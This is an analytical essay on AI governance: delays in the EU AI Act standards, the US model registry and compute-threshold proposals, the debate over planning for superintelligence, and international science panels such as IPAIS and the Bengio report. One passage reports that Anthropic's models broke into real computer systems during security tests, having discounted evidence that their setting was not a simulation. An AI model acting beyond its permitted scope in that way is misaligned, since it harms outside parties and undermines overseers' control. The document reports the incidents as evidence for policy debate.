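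Measures to reduce risk had a different weakness. The EU's research centre examined eight promising AI standards and found all of them middling or poor in maturity and detail. By contrast, the Commission's specifications for HIV and coronavirus tests laid down how many experiments to run, who should administer the test and what score it must reach. The main international standard on software safety even recommends against using AI where a failure could endanger people. Engineers can check ordinary software piece by piece, as they would an engine. Pouget and Zuhdi compared machine learning systems to the human body, because nobody designed the workings of either by hand, and assessors have to rely on extensive testing instead.

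General-purpose models make both problems worse. Risk assessment starts from a product's intended use, and GPT-4 has no specific intended use. A company that builds a medical tool on such a model is responsible for the tool but does not control how the model was trained. They recommended standard disclosures about training data, biases and limits, so that the company at least knows what it is buying. They also urged the EU to hire AI experts for its market authorities and notified bodies, because imprecise standards leave more to the judgment of the people who apply them.

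### The standards as they stood in late 2026

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's deadlines of April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The second deadline was already unrealistic when the Commission set it in June 2025, since Euronews (2025) had reported in April that the two bodies expected the work to run into 2026.

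The Commission's own staff had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. Pouget had expected outside consultants to do the checking, but the Commission had decided not to use them for the AI standards. In October 2025 the standards bodies took what they called an exceptional measure, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a draft does well in the consultation, they skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. This saves time, but a flaw raised during the consultation can end up in the published standard.

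The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It gained legal effect on 14 October, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records. The standard sets out how a company should organise its work and leaves accuracy tests to other standards. Pouget had considered such rules useful but insufficient.

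The rest are still in preparation. In May 2026 the committee sent out three more drafts for consultation: CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) that deals with logging, and CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity. The draft on accuracy and robustness, the properties that Pouget thought nobody could test properly, is further behind. DIN, Germany's standards institute, lists its edition for January 2027 in *AI trustworthiness framework*.

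By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It refers companies to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

The delay led the EU to amend the AI Act. Parliament approved the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June 2026, and the member states approved it on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the high-risk duties to when standards and other support were ready, but the legislators chose fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

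| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The preamble, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, attributes the postponement to late standards and guidance, and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. It also clarifies that once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the new date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. The postponement therefore gives companies a reason to launch early.

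In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes more cosmetic than real and wrote that Brussels had only gained time. She considers the Act's requirements for high-risk systems excessive, so she would solve the problem by relaxing them, whereas Pouget wanted to defend them.

Events most resemble the second of Pouget's three outcomes, in which the standards are not finished in time. He expected assessors and market authorities to struggle through without them. He did not foresee that legislators would postpone the dates instead, so the inconsistent rulings he feared have not had a chance to happen.

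The delay is weaker evidence for his claim that good standards are technically impossible. Pouget and Zuhdi say a standard usually takes about three years to develop, and the Commission had allowed less than two. EN 18286 arrived three years and two months after the request, which is close to the usual time. The standard on accuracy and robustness will be a better test of his claim.

Weak standards also remain possible, and outsiders still cannot easily see who is writing them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission answered that it had no record of the experts' employers. It cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This is only modestly reassuring,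 because an independent expert may be a consultant with industry clients. The complainants had asked for consultants to disclose their clients.

The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's reply (2026). But two days later she asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

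## Frontier models: the registry proposal, the superintelligence dispute and the Bletchley summit

By mid-2023 China already required companies to file information about their algorithms, and the EU planned something similar. But US officials knew only what the developers of the largest models chose to tell them. On 12 July, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a compulsory but confidential registry. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and technology at the University of Toronto, had advised OpenAI since 2018. Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publishing company.

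### What developers would register

Under the proposal, governments would set a threshold based on a model's size and capabilities, measuring size by, for example, the number of parameters or the computing power used in training. The threshold would be near or slightly above GPT-4, so mainly the next generation of models would have to be registered. Developers of models above it would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, but would not hand over the model or the data files. In the United States, the office could be part of the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. According to the proposal, existing law might allow the government to begin without action by Congress.

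The proposal would also make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or to use its services. Customers would then have a reason to ask for proof of registration, and a developer that hid a model from the government would lose its lawful buyers.

Hadfield and colleagues expected almost everyone who registered to be harmless. They thought the register would help by drawing attention to anyone who evaded such a light requirement. But the proposal doesn't explain how officials would find a developer that keeps a model for its own use and so has no customers to ask questions.

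| Scheme | Who has to report | Who can see the information | What else the scheme demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed model registry | Developers of models near or above GPT-4's level | Government | Nothing at first |
| EU draft AI Act, mid-2023 | Developers of foundation models | The public | Substantive requirements for the models |
| Licensing | Anyone who wants to carry out a licensed activity | Depends on the law | Permission in advance |
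| Biden's executive order | Developers of models above a computing threshold | Government | Test results and security details for some models |

The registry proposal presented licensing as a possible later step for particular uses, such as running the power grid. In practice, registration could differ little from licensing, because officials could de-register a model over an inadequate or deceptive filing, and nobody could then lawfully use it. China's algorithm registry moved toward licensing in 2023.

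The authors also argued that it was not "democratically legitimate" for companies alone to have full information about such consequential technology. Confidentiality weakens this argument too, because their register would share the information with some officials while the public would learn little more than before.

### Biden's order and the 2024 blueprint

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 put part of the idea into practice. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers had to notify the government of any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. If such a model could also be used for dangerous purposes, they had to report their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of tests that tried to provoke harmful behaviour. No model had passed the computing threshold when the paper came out in September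 2024.

Cuéllar noted that a recent Carnegie piece, presumably his own, had recommended the disclosure of training runs. The order does resemble the proposal, but others had proposed similar reporting by then, so the resemblance does not prove influence. The order also left out the ban on using unregistered models. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, so a president could begin without new legislation, as Cuéllar and his co-authors had guessed. That route also made the reporting duty easy to abolish, and the duty ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

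Hadfield co-wrote the 2024 blueprint, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it. Under the proposal, developers would register a model before release and check the entry twice a year. The entry would include details of hardware, security, safety tests and monitoring after release. Fines would be a percentage of annual turnover. McKernon and colleagues would have preferred to set the threshold by capability, but they judged the available tests inadequate, so they used the number of parameters, training compute and the amount of training data instead. They warned that a specialised biology model could be dangerous below all three thresholds.

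They denied that the registry was a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they listed measures it could later enable, including licences, compulsory off-switches and restricted access to the most powerful models. A company that feared those measures would have good reason to oppose the registry too.

### Regulating developers instead of models

In July 2025 Carnegie published *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, in which Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) rejected the threshold that both the order and the registry relied on. They wanted the law to cover large AI developers rather than particular models. Dean Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper.

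Their main example was SB 1047, a California bill that also set its threshold at 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons about a question before answering and does better when it has more time. A threshold for training compute doesn't count the computing power a model uses while answering. The much smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, although it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

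Training compute is also hard to define. Regulators would have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the generation of artificial training data. They would also have to decide whether to count a cheaper model built on a more efficient design that a registered model produced. Companies could exploit these rules to stay just below the registration threshold. Some dangers have nothing to do with any one model, such as a foreign government stealing a valuable algorithm or an employee sabotaging safety systems.

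Ball and Ramakrishnan compared AI developers with banks, whose products change quickly and whose safety depends on the whole firm. Their sample law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

Their criticism of compute thresholds has held up well. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, so Biden's order would not have required Anthropic to report them. backslashN (2026) observed in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this is also bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute.

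A lower threshold has the opposite problem of covering too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. The 2023 registry proposal is less affected by the first problem because it included capabilities, but officials would have had to keep raising a threshold set near GPT-4.

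A spending test can miss a dangerous model that was cheap to build, but a law could easily combine the two approaches by using spending to decide which companies must register and still requiring an entry for each model. California did something similar in SB 53, a 2025 law. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

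### US federal policy in late 2026

The federal government still had no compulsory register, but it had moved towards reviewing models before release. In June 2026 Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The review was voluntary and gave officials no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House finished a framework for the tests in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

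An executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry followed on 29 September. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six companies accepted voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The six, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, later agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), but neither the deadline nor the accord is binding.

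Three bills in Congress would go much further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that the "voluntary" review is less optional in practice than on paper. The original FRONTIER Act was closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach because it set different duties for developers of different sizes (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

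Hadfield and colleagues had expected registration to come first and give governments the knowledge they needed for licensing. If the MONITOR Act passes, the United States will introduce licensing without first gaining that knowledge from registration.

### O'Shaughnessy's case against planning for superintelligence

In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argued that leaders were giving too much weight to the most speculative dangers of frontier models. British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had referred to the threat of "superintelligent" AI after meeting the heads of AI companies, and Biden had described an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could overtake human thinking.

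O'Shaughnessy argued that the urgency came from extrapolating a recent trend, in which more data and computing power had produced better systems. Many trends in machine learning had been short-lived, and this one could end if developers ran out of good text or investors stopped paying for ever larger training runs. The models also invented facts and handled unfamiliar events poorly, and fixing this might require breakthroughs that would never come. He added that success at some tasks did not imply general intelligence. Companies had spent huge sums on self-driving cars with little success, and he expected leadership and emotional intelligence to be even harder for AI than driving.

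He saw AI as another stage in the growing use of mathematics and data, which had raised problems of privacy and fairness for decades. A focus on superintelligence could draw attention away from these problems. For example, the commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then available. They contained little about the reliability or economic effects of the products that companies were already selling.

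Fear of superintelligence could also make drastic measures look reasonable. O'Shaughnessy worried about harsher limits on China's access to chips, and about licences for training advanced models, which small companies and open-source developers would struggle to get. Treating AI as an emergency would move decisions to bodies such as the National Security Council and the G7. Civil society groups and poorer countries have little say in those bodies, though civil society had the most expertise on AI and civil rights.

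His complaint about the White House commitments also applies to the registry, because the registry's threshold would have exempted most of the AI people were using in 2023. He did not object to registration itself.

### His doubts and his advice after three years

The doubts about technical progress look weaker now. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. O'Shaughnessy was right that progress would need more than additional data and computing power, but he treated this as a reason for doubt, and the new methods arrived within about a year.

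AI has since begun to accelerate its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, an independent evaluator, thought most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with research. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

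O'Shaughnessy's concern about reliability was sounder. By September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, as CBS News reported. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. O'Shaughnessy had described this trouble with unfamiliar situations. He had also written that people usually still play the central role in seemingly autonomous AI, but in these cases the models acted against outsiders without anyone intending it.

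O'Shaughnessy allowed that evidence might one day make superintelligence "more than just science fiction". AI that speeds up AI research is evidence of that kind, though none of this proves that superintelligence will arrive.

Some parts of his advice depend on these doubts more than others. The warning about excluded voices holds whether or not superintelligence is near, because secret decisions can go wrong either way. It also fits 2026, when the White House did not publish its testing framework and made its accord with six companies. Privacy and discrimination also need attention however AI develops, though the share they deserve depends partly on how large the other risks are. His objection to drastic measures depends most on the technical doubts. He expected such measures to have serious drawbacks and minimal benefits, but the benefits of licensing look larger now than they did in 2023.

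### A climate panel for AI

Governments that disagree about such risks need evidence they can all trust. On 27 October 2023, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for a scientific body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. IPAIS would regularly assess what AI could do, how fast it was improving and what dangers it posed. It would also estimate when AI might reach particular milestones and develop measures of progress where none existed.

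The panel would have no power to regulate or make policy. The proposal called for experts from around the world, stable funding and freedom from political and commercial pressure. The panel would also have to protect companies' intellectual property so that they would trust it with detailed information. These aims conflict, because a panel that cannot compel disclosure depends on the goodwill of the companies it assesses and may be unable to publish the evidence behind its conclusions. METR had the same problem at Anthropic in 2026.

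Three of the seven authors had strong ties to the industry. Dario Amodei was chief executive of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman ran the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt had been chief executive of Google. They knew the technology well, but two of them led companies whose models the panel would examine. The panel would cover only safety and security and leave other questions to other bodies, an approach O'Shaughnessy had warned against a month earlier.

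One of these companies, Anthropic, announced on 21 January 2026 that Cuéllar had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of the company's board and advises its leaders (Anthropic, 2026). Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose new trustees in consultation with it. The company chose the first trustees, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

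The appointment came more than two years after the registry and IPAIS proposals, so it is not evidence that Anthropic influenced them. But Cuéllar was still Carnegie's president and planned to stay until July. Until he left, he led an institution that publishes on AI regulation while helping to oversee a company that such regulation would cover.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley

Five days after the IPAIS proposal, Sunak opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On 9 November, Cuéllar (2023) called the summit "a major diplomatic breakthrough" in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, and South Korea and France agreed to host further summits. A panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would write a report on the science of AI safety.

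Cuéllar's most important claim was that twenty-eight governments, including China, Brazil, India and Indonesia, had committed to testing advanced models before release. This is wrong, because he merged two documents. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which gives developers a strong responsibility for safety, including through testing, but contains no commitment to test models before release. A separate statement by the summit's British chair covered government testing of new models, but alongside the companies it listed only the EU and ten countries, which did not include China, Brazil, India or Indonesia.

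The mistake matters because China's participation made the supposed commitment remarkable. The testing statement was not binding, and the countries behind it were mostly American allies. China's signature on the Declaration was still an achievement, but the Declaration committed Beijing to little beyond further talks.

Before the summit, more than 100 organisations and experts, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, wrote to Sunak that it was a missed opportunity because it focused on remote dangers and gave too little say to the people AI was already affecting. Cuéllar acknowledged that delegates disagreed about how much attention to give to bias, disinformation and lost jobs. He also reported that one industry delegate expected that, between 2025 and 2030, AI systems would pose a risk of behaviour that people might struggle to control. The break-ins of 2026 make that warning seem reasonable.

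He claimed a substantial role for Carnegie, writing that its staff had worked behind the scenes with the British government, helped to sketch out an AI institute, and argued for both the scientific panel and testing before release. The government's list of participants confirms that Carnegie attended, but attendance is little evidence of influence. France and Canada had suggested a climate-style panel in 2018, before Carnegie proposed one.

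### From IPAIS to the Bengio report and the UN panel

Bengio's group published its first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. Like the proposed IPAIS, the report summarised evidence on capabilities and risks without making policy recommendations. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated advisers, while the authors kept control of the content. But the British government provides the secretariat, so the report lacks the independent institutional base that Suleyman and colleagues wanted. It also relies mainly on published research and has no special access to what companies know.

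In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a more permanent body, the forty-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its members serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual summary meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel has the global membership proposed for IPAIS, but it also covers AI's opportunities and social effects as well as its dangers, which addresses part of O'Shaughnessy's criticism. Like IPAIS, however, it cannot compel companies to disclose anything, a problem the model registry was meant to solve.
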